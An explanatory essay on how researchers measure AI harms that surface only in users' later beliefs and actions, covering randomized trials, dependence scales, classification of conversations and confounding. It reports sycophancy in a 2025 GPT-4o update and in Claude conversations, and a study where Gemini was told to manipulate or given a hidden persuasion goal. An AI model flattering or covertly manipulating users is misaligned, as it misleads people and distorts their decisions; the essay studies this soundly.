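# Measuring AI harms that appear only in what users later do

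## Failures that show only in what users later do

Developers mostly test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by sending them prompts and having a person or a program score the answers for accuracy, toxicity, dangerous content or some other property. This output-level evaluation does not measure any effect on a person. It works well for detecting a false statement or a recipe for a poison, but badly for detecting harms that lie in what users later believe, feel or do. To find those harms, researchers have to study the users.

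Suppose someone on the way to work tells a chatbot that they turned the key twice, and asks whether the door is locked. The chatbot replies that it almost certainly is. Most people would leave it there, but the same reply every morning for weeks may harm someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive doubts drive repeated rituals. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains how. Exposure and response prevention is the psychological treatment for OCD with the most evidence behind it. Patients face what they fear without resolving the doubt, and so learn that the catastrophe does not come. Reassurance removes the doubt before they can learn this. The relief is temporary, and according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, seeking reassurance helps to maintain the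 symptoms in the long term. Relatives eventually get tired of answering, but a chatbot keeps answering, and the user can rephrase the question until the reply fits the fear exactly.

Nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI has this effect. Zaboski and colleagues infer it from what happens when relatives give the reassurance. Still, the case shows why such a harm would be hard to detect. Every reply in the series is accurate and kind, so a reviewer who read all of them might find nothing wrong. Counting hours of use would not help much either, since someone who drafts emails with a chatbot all day may be perfectly well. Zaboski and colleagues would instead ask whether the user stopped because the task was finished or because the answer finally felt right.

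### Three failures

Dependence is reliance that persists or grows although it no longer serves the user, or that leaves the user less able to manage without the AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support arrived. (That is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed in those months may explain part of the drop.)

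A user can also end up with distorted beliefs, meaning a less accurate picture of the world or of their own situation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. That answer is reasonable once, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship.

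Weakened accountability means that people stop checking and taking responsibility for decisions that are still theirs to make. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, also cited by Bengio and colleagues, people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

All three require looking outside the conversation to measure a downstream outcome, which is something a user believes, feels or does after using the AI.

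### What a score for answers leaves out

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the problem. It describes interaction harms as those that arise from repeated use and can't be identified from a single answer. Single-prompt tests miss both compositional harms, in which each response is benign but the repetition does damage, and emergent harms, in which the troubling behaviour starts only after several turns. For example, models express selfhood, emotion or relationship much more often later in a conversation than in their first reply. Longer test conversations reveal emergent behaviour fairly easily, but compositional harm is harder to detect because the repetitions may be days apart.

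Standard test sets also assume what Ibrahim and colleagues call a "universal" user. How much this matters depends on the subject, and it seems to matter a good deal for health and money. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without any information about the person asking and once with a profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, chronic illness and little support, adding the profile lowered the rating from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, ratings stayed the same or rose slightly.

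Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing facts themselves. Adding up to five personal details to the prompts did not fully close it. The size of the drop is uncertain because nobody checked the rating model against human experts at scale, but all three models showed a drop in both subjects.

A classifier can detect manipulative language in a reply, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether the language changed anyone's decision. The gap between a reply's text and its effect can be very large even within one session. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever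 they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, who often left out symptoms, the models mentioned one in roughly 66% to 73% of cases. Those participants then included a relevant condition in their own final answers less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. Someone grading only the transcripts would have seen the drop in the models' performance but missed the further drop in the participants' final answers.

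### The comparison with what would have happened

Even a careful record of how users fare is not enough, because harm is a comparison. Write *Y* for some outcome in a person's life, *Y*(with) for its value if the person uses the AI, and *Y*(without) for its value if the same person over the same period does not. The causal effect of the AI on that person is then

*Y*(with) − *Y*(without).

The "without" can also stand for another version of the model, if that is the choice at hand.

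Ruth and Tomas are two invented users with OCD. Each asks a chatbot about the front door every morning for eight weeks, in the same words, and gets the same replies, so their transcripts are identical. Let *Y* be the number of minutes a day each user spends on checking at the end of the eight weeks. *Y* is 60 for both.

| | *Y*(with) | *Y*(without) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 60 | 0 |
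| Tomas | 60 | 20 | +40 |

Without the chatbot, Ruth would have phoned her sister, who answers at once and never refuses. As Zaboski and colleagues also say, a person like that undermines treatment in the same way as a chatbot, so the chatbot changed nothing for her. Tomas had started therapy, and his family had agreed to stop answering. Without the chatbot, he would have had to tolerate the doubt and would have improved. If Ruth's alternative had been an internet forum that frightened her into 90 minutes of checking a day, her effect would have been −30, and the chatbot would have helped her.

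Neither the transcripts nor the final outcomes distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires *Y*(without), which nobody can observe for people who did use the chatbot. Researchers can instead run a randomized trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the group without the AI shows on average what would have happened to the other group without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials from benchmarks. A benchmark compares model outputs with a fixed test set, whereas a trial assigns human participants to have or not have the AI and measures the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. The paper also warns against calling the result "uplift", a popular term that implies an improvement, because the effect may be positive, negative or zero. An average effect can also hide differences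 between people. The mean effect for Ruth and Tomas is 20 minutes, although the AI did not have an effect of that size on either of them.

### Why this is a question of alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, or in those people's real interests. These two goals can diverge in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, raters compare candidate answers, and training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely. Raters judge the answers on the spot, which Anderson and colleagues accept for coding or summarizing, where success shows immediately. For relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, they argue that the answer that pleases now often differs from the one that serves the person later, and that the method rewards the pleasing one. Later outcomes are sparse, noisy and expensive to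 collect, so training relies on more plentiful signals. In the romance example, a rater who sees a single exchange will tend to prefer the comforting reply, and no later rating corrects for the lost weeks.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed users' views and actions whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the results. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Its tests before release did not catch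 the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* the company launched the update because users rated it well in A/B tests, where different users get different versions. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use evolves over time.

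This is good evidence that users can approve of answers that don't serve their interests. It is weaker evidence that researchers need to study users, because the flattery was in the answers and a test for it might well have found it. Developers now look for it. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures don't show whether anyone in that 25% went on to make a worse decision than they would have made alone.

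### Could better tests of answers be enough?

A sceptic can grant nearly all of this and still think that the remedy is better output-level evaluation. Tests could run over many turns to catch harm that builds up, and a second model could play a thousand different users to catch harm that depends on the user. Such tests can run before release and again on every new version, and they expose nobody to harm. This is a serious position, and Ibrahim and colleagues partly agree with it. They count automated tests with realistic simulated users as interactive evaluation, and they expect that once human experiments have tied a model's behaviour to an effect on people, a cheap test for that behaviour can replace some later studies.

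The sceptic is right only if the features that testers score track what happens to people, including with new models and in new settings. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They note that if manipulative behaviour were strongly associated with its results, measuring the behaviour could be a workable test before release. In nine studies at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India either talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health, or read static cards. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained manipulative tactics when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two conditions did not differ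 significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or actions on policy, though both had more effect than the cards on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* change in the intended direction. In finance and health, the explicit instruction did make a difference on some measures of belief, so there is some link between tactics and effects, but on this evidence it is too irregular for counting tactics to replace measuring how people's beliefs and actions change.

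Simulated users would also have to behave like real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients did better than the people, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real users, and were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) found that the best simulation's estimates of how often people rely on an AI's answer were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. The models in the Bean and the Wang and Hu studies are some way behind current ones, and a newer model may play a patient more convincingly, but testing that would require new data from people for comparison.

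The hardest condition for a simulation to meet comes from *Y*(without). To replace a trial, the simulation would have to predict correctly both what users do between conversations and what they would have done with no conversations at all, including whether Tomas's family would have kept its word. The sceptic has a stronger case when a developer only wants to choose between a new version and an old one. The comparison is then *Y*(new) − *Y*(old), which doesn't involve life without AI, and a test that only ranked the versions correctly would be useful. Its ranking would still need checking against real users at least once. Bengio and colleagues found little longitudinal research (studies that measure the same people repeatedly) on sustained chatbot use, so there is not much to check the ranking against for harms that take months to develop.

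## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

To test a worry such as "people are growing dependent on chatbots", researchers need to choose an outcome to record for each person, a comparison condition, and a time span. The time span depends on the harm, because people can stop checking an AI's answers within an hour, whereas a skill may take months to fade.

Researchers should choose their measures and comparisons before the data arrive. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a team that picks its main outcome afterwards will be tempted to pick that one. The remedy is preregistration, which means filing the hypothesis, the measures and the planned analysis in a dated record before collecting data. The team can still change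 its plans if it reports the changes. For example, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pools studies that checked people's reports of their media use against logs. The researchers had planned to compare several kinds of media, but they found too few studies of most kinds and reported that they had narrowed the comparison to phones and social media.

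### Candidate measures

| Failure | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Questionnaire on craving, distress and loss of control | Reliance that users don't notice |
| | Performance on a task without the AI | Emotional reliance, and whether the person needs the skill |
| | Use after a break | Whether people return from habit or because the AI helps |
| Distorted beliefs | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Beliefs that nobody can check |
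| | Calibration | Ignorance, if people admit to it |
| | The same questions some weeks later | Harm from acting on a belief that has since faded |
| Weakened accountability | Share of planted errors caught | How people check when errors are rare |
| | Rate of overriding the AI | Whether the overrides were right |
| | Willingness to justify a decision | Whether the reasons played any part in it |

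Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who answers ten questions with an average confidence of 85% and gets six right is overconfident by 25 points. Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. If a chatbot raises a user's score from six to seven out of ten and her average confidence from 60% to 95%, she knows more than before but is worse at telling when to look further.

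Both measures need questions with known answers, but many of the beliefs at stake concern questions without them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Claude and found that where a conversation risked distorting the user's picture of reality, the distortion was most often about what another person thinks or feels. A study could check such beliefs by recruiting couples and comparing one partner's guess about what the other thinks or feels with the other's own answer.

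Override rates do not show whether reviewers overrode the right answers. For example, if an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, two reviewers could each override it 20 times with different results. One who corrects the 20 errors ends with 100 right decisions, while one who overrules 20 correct answers ends with 60. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, therefore distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). It also notes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

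To measure over-reliance, researchers must know which advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

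These figures do not carry over to a clinic, since no real AI made the suggestions and the experimenters chose the error rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Comparing right with wrong suggestions also doesn't show how the readers would have done with no suggestion. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal posts, addressed this by including a group without AI. Participants with AI got one correct suggestion and one planted error. Some errors were near misses, such as a plausible but wrong section of the law, and others were plainly irrelevant. A team also has to define "catching" an error. Some of the earlier experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*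 (2026) recorded whether people copied or corrected the AI's text, while others recorded only whether the final decision was right.

### Do dependence scales measure dependence?

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept that researchers want to study. Consistent answers don't establish this, because ten differently worded questions about how much someone likes a chatbot will get consistent answers without measuring dependence. According to the review *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, widely used scales score well on consistency, with values of 0.87 to 0.92 on a statistic whose maximum is 1, but they measure different but overlapping things.

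Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed the questions used in 37 studies of problematic AI use. Many came from scales for smartphones, social media or computers, and one study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The questions often did not match the study's own definition of the problem. Of seven studies that defined it as relying on AI to think, only two mainly asked about that, while three asked about addictive behaviour. One scale mixed "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A total score from these items cannot distinguish a compulsive user from an attached one, or from someone who just finds ChatGPT useful. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) similarly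 criticises existing scales because people who use a model heavily to save time may get similar scores to people who use it to cope with loneliness.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared such scales with people's own views of whether they were dependent. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed 290 people in the US aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent on one. Yet their average scores were on the "disagree" side of all the dependence scales. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, and their median answer to the statement that they could not bear to lose access was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible.

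People who felt more dependent did tend to score higher on the items that best separated the two groups, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. Even so, their scores were often low enough that a researcher who counted only people who agreed with the items would have missed many of the 74. In their own words, participants described turning to AI first for almost everything, handing over decisions and feeling their abilities fade. "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot," one wrote. Feeling dependent was also much more closely related to how often people used AI (a correlation of 0.53) than to how long their sessions lasted (0.17).

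The scales may still be right. The questionnaire reminded participants that dependence isn't always harmful, as with glasses, so some of the 74 may have been reporting harmless reliance. An addiction scale should give those people low scores. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Either few of those users had a problem or the items describe only extreme cases, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

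Researchers can detect reliance from behaviour, without people having to describe themselves as dependent. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. On the easier ones, using a chatbot took 10 seconds longer on average than working alone. People who had just done two tasks with the chatbot still chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had started on their own. Their reliance grew without serving them, though over minutes and not months.

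### What people report and what they do

People are poor at reporting their own use of technology. Across 66 comparisons, Parry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, so one accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The average report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Over-reporting was as common as under-reporting, so no simple correction would help. Questionnaires on problematic use correlated with logs at only 0.25, but this is less of a concern because such questionnaires should measure trouble rather than hours of use.

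Those studies predate today's chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors among 52 people who donated their chat histories. A model sorted their personal questions by what they wanted from the AI, such as a decision, a moral judgement or help in weighing options. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the AI to decide ranked first in the histories but third in the self-reports. Participants may have understood the categories differently from the model, although 92% of them agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate.

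People's confidence in their ability to check answers may also be misplaced. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 95.4% of people were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The radiologists' results are a reason to test that ability with planted errors before trusting people's confidence in it.

Questions about responsibility can also mislead. In one study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending and rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and at 40.8 when it was a human. On that measure AI strengthens accountability, but the rating doesn't show whether anyone checked more carefully. Ratings can also differ from actions when people judge others. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment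 for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, yet punished them about equally. Asking people to justify a decision does not solve this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing an automated system could give reasons for what they did even though their accuracy showed that they found the task hard.

Researchers still need self-report for loneliness, regret or the wish to use a chatbot less, because logs don't reliably show these. Ibrahim and colleagues list the Decision Regret Scale, a validated questionnaire, alongside behavioural measures such as whether people follow the AI's suggestions afterwards. It makes sense to measure behaviour directly when that is the concern, and to use self-report for feelings.

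### When is a change a harm?

A sound measure may show that people have lost a skill without showing that they were harmed. In Sharma and colleagues' account, an AI disempowers users to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A lost skill matters only if losing it has one of these effects, so they do not count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS as disempowered. Deference, such as following a doctor's advice, is not a harm in itself either.

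Disempowerment can also happen without any loss of skill. In another of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and has an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, the AI has disempowered her, even though she could have written it herself.

GPS receivers can fail, so the same loss of navigation skill can be acceptable for one person and dangerous for another. A driver in a city would lose a few minutes, while a sailor far from shore might lose the boat. A study therefore needs some estimate of how often people will have to manage without the AI and what would happen to them when they do. For the doctors who detected fewer tumours unaided after AI support arrived, the harm depends on how often the system is unavailable and how often it is wrong, since they need the skill to notice its mistakes.

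A critic can object that researchers are imposing their own ideal of self-reliance, in which people write their own letters and make up their own minds. Many people don't share that ideal. When Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 participants how an AI should respond to personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. Scoring every request for a decision as harm would disregard the preference of those six.

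One reply is to let users set the standard. In the same study, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. But they answered after seeing an analysis of their own use, which may have influenced what some of them regretted. Users can also be too lenient, since someone whose beliefs have drifted far enough will see nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues treat remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" as a sign that harm has occurred, but warn that their absence does not show that there was no harm.

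The objection is strongest for skills and decision-making styles, where researchers can ask people before the study which abilities they want to keep and score the results against those answers. It is much weaker for beliefs, because a false belief about a drug dose is bad for almost anyone. For accountability, the user's view isn't the only one that matters, since a loan applicant also has a stake in whether the bank's clerk checked the AI's recommendation.

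### Four comparisons

A comparison with no AI gives the total effect, *Y*(with) − *Y*(without). Users' own estimates of this effect are unreliable. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, people expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the groups working with and without it differed by only 7.5 seconds. Researchers also need to define "no AI", because people without a chatbot may search the web, phone a friend or leave the question alone. A study that forbids all of these compares the AI with a situation that doesn't occur outside the study.

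A developer about to release an update may care more about *Y*(new) − *Y*(old). This comparison is practical because nobody has to give up the product, but it cannot reveal a harm that both versions share. If Tomas would spend 40 extra minutes a day checking his door with either version, the difference is zero.

Researchers can test which behaviour causes harm by comparing versions of a model that differ in that behaviour, but the result depends on which versions they choose. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. People sought judgements or decisions from the AI at a rate of 5.4% with the affirming chatbot, 5.5% with the contradicting one and 4.4% with the balanced one. Without the balanced chatbot, the researchers would have seen no effect of the model's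 behaviour.

A human helper is the right comparison for finding out whether an effect is specific to AI. The effect on Ruth was not, since her sister would have reassured her just as readily. This comparison is hard to arrange because human helpers cost money and differ from one another. In a preregistered experiment with 520 people, Cheng and colleagues instead had an AI pose as another participant. People sought a judgement or decision in 20.0% of their messages when they believed they were talking to an AI, and in 11.1% when the partner was labelled "human". The AI posing as a participant had different instructions, so the gap may come from its behaviour as well as from the label. The experiment also doesn't show what a friend who knows the user would have done.

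### A worked specification

Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages an AI had drafted and later regretted it because the messages didn't feel like their own. A study could test a related worry, that people who let a chatbot write their difficult messages, such as apologies and complaints, become worse at writing them.

The researchers recruit adults who have a chatbot write such messages at least once a week, test their unaided writing, and ask whether they want to be able to write these messages without help. They then randomly assign participants to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group keeps the usual chatbot, another gets the same model with instructions to comment on the user's own draft, and the third uses no AI for these messages but may ask other people. At the end, everyone writes two messages unaided for set situations, and raters who don't know who was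 in which group score from 1 to 7 how well each message does what its writer wanted. This score is the main outcome, and the main comparison is between the usual chatbot and no AI. The commenting version shows whether changing the model's behaviour would help. The researchers also record regret over messages sent during the eight weeks as a possible harm. The benefits they record are the time saved, the stress avoided, the number of difficult messages people sent instead of putting them off, and whether the dispute ended. Four weeks after the restrictions end, they repeat the writing test and record how much people use the chatbot. They preregister the smallest drop in score that would matter, the number of participants needed to detect it, and how they will handle dropouts. They also commit to reporting results separately for people who do and do not want to keep the skill. If people who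 don't want to keep it write somewhat worse but send more of the messages they had been putting off, and regret no more of them, the researchers will not count the drop as a harm.

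## What surveys and conversation records can show

A trial like the one on difficult messages takes months and measures only the harms its designers thought of. Developers already hold records of how people use their chatbots, and researchers can survey those people without changing what they do. Studies based on these records and surveys are observational, meaning nobody assigns participants to use the AI or go without it. They can show how often a worrying pattern occurs and whether it is becoming more common. They provide much weaker evidence of causal effects, because researchers cannot observe *Y*(without) for anyone who chose to use the chatbot.

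### Classifying conversations at scale

No team can read a million conversations, and most users would not want one to. Sharma and colleagues had language models do the reading. They took 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 and followed the method of Clio, a tool for analysing conversations while protecting users' privacy. It worked in four steps:

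1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, along with those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the user forms a distorted picture of reality, leaves moral judgements to the AI, or hands over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. If a rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened.
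3. The stronger model wrote a short description of what the user and the AI did.
4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without quoting anyone word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion, such as an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

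These figures measure the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows whether harm occurred. If Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulating her, whether her beliefs become less accurate depends on what the partner is like, and whether she acts against her own values depends on what those values are. Privacy rules also limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not see what a user wrote a week later. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where the doctor's control over prescriptions and information always creates a potential for disempowerment, even if no disempowerment follows.

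Some users wrote in their conversations that they had ended a relationship because of a belief the AI had confirmed, and others that they regretted sending a message it had drafted. The classifier found such signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. It looked for these signs where the potential for distortion was moderate as well as severe, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076% with severe potential.

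Sharma and colleagues say their estimates of actual harm are likely a lower bound, since users who regret following bad advice may never return to say so. Most users who showed signs of reality distortion still held the distorted belief.

This is a good argument that the classifier missed cases, but it may also have flagged some wrongly. The 0.048% corresponds to about 720 conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1 in 5,000 of the 1.5 million, that would account for 300 of them, and the confidence interval doesn't cover such errors. In validation, more than 95% of the model's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise rates.

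Even a perfect classifier would not show whether Claude caused a user's distorted beliefs. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users came looking for confirmation and built on it when they got it. Some of them, like Ruth, might have got the same answer elsewhere without the chatbot. The 0.048% may well be a lower bound on how often distorted beliefs accompany the use of Claude, but not on how often Claude caused them.

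In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for each of the three risks, and also for conversations with signs of actual reality distortion. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because regret was one of the signs used to identify those cases. The higher approval elsewhere fits the worry, raised by the GPT-4o update, that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

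Other teams protect privacy in similar ways. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot conversations, automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and the like before the researchers received the data. The analysts then worked only with classifier outputs and simple measures such as sentence length, and every published figure covers more than 200 users. Deleting names is not always enough, because a summary of a small group can give away an unusual story. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks of this kind. Privacy also has a cost in accuracy, since analysts who can't read the transcripts can't easily check a strange result. During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the group summaries were not always faithful to the conversations behind them. (Whether users should have to consent to such analysis is a separate question.)

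### Linking conversations to a survey

Researchers can learn more about the people behind transcripts by surveying them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) joined OpenAI's conversation records to a survey of the same users. They selected heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud, and a random sample of the mode's other users for comparison. The heavy users had been among the top 1,000 by number of messages in that mode on at least one day. The team used classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking support, expressing affection or using pet names, and stored only the resulting labels under each user's internal identifier. They then offered both groups 11 multiple-choice questions through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and matched the 4,076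 replies to the labels.

People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more of these signs in their conversations. This is useful evidence that the classifiers pick up something users would recognize, but it comes from only about 400 people who answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. They may also be unusual because they chose to answer. The survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

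The records also showed that emotional use is uneven. Most heavy users triggered most of the classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered them in more than half. An average over all users would hide this small group, who may be most at risk.

Researchers outside the companies have to ask users for their records. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main use, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship. Some of this was role-play, and a user who takes part in a fictional love scene isn't necessarily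 attached to the chatbot. Even so, a study that asked only about people's main use would have missed much of this use.

In the same survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, while those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. It is tempting to conclude that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy. But people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use a chatbot for companionship, and they also tended to have lower well-being. Something that affects both the use of the AI and the outcome is called a confounder, and it can create an association out of nothing. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

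| | Use a companion | Don't use one | Loneliness, with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with few friends | 60 | 40 | 7 |
| 100 people with many friends | 20 | 80 | 3 |

The users' average loneliness is (60 × 7 + 20 × 3) / 80 = 6.0, while the non-users' average is 4.3. The gap disappears if researchers compare users and non-users with the same number of friends. But researchers can adjust only for things they have measured, and Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect basic facts such as users' gender or earlier experience with AI.

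Phang and colleagues' own work contains an example of confounding. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. Talking aloud might draw people into emotional exchanges, or people who want such exchanges might choose voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the accompanying trial, which assigned voice at random and found no clear sign that voice users' conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations choose voice.

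Unhappiness may also lead people to seek a companion (reverse causation), and a single survey can't distinguish this from harm. The sign of the association also varies between surveys. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. The effect may differ between these groups, or different kinds of people may take up companions in the two places.

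### Surveying the same people again

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Participants took four surveys, four months apart, and in each one between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

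A common way to analyse such data is a cross-lagged model. Let *L* be a person's loneliness, *C* their social use of chatbots, and *t* the number of the survey. The model is a pair of equations:

*L*(*t*) = *a* · *L*(*t* − 1) + *b* · *C*(*t* − 1) + error

*C*(*t*) = *c* · *C*(*t* − 1) + *d* · *L*(*t* − 1) + error

Suppose two people are equally lonely in January, but one uses chatbots more. If *b* is positive, the model predicts that the heavier user will be lonelier in May. If *d* is positive, the model predicts that the lonelier of two people who use chatbots equally in January will use them more in May. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

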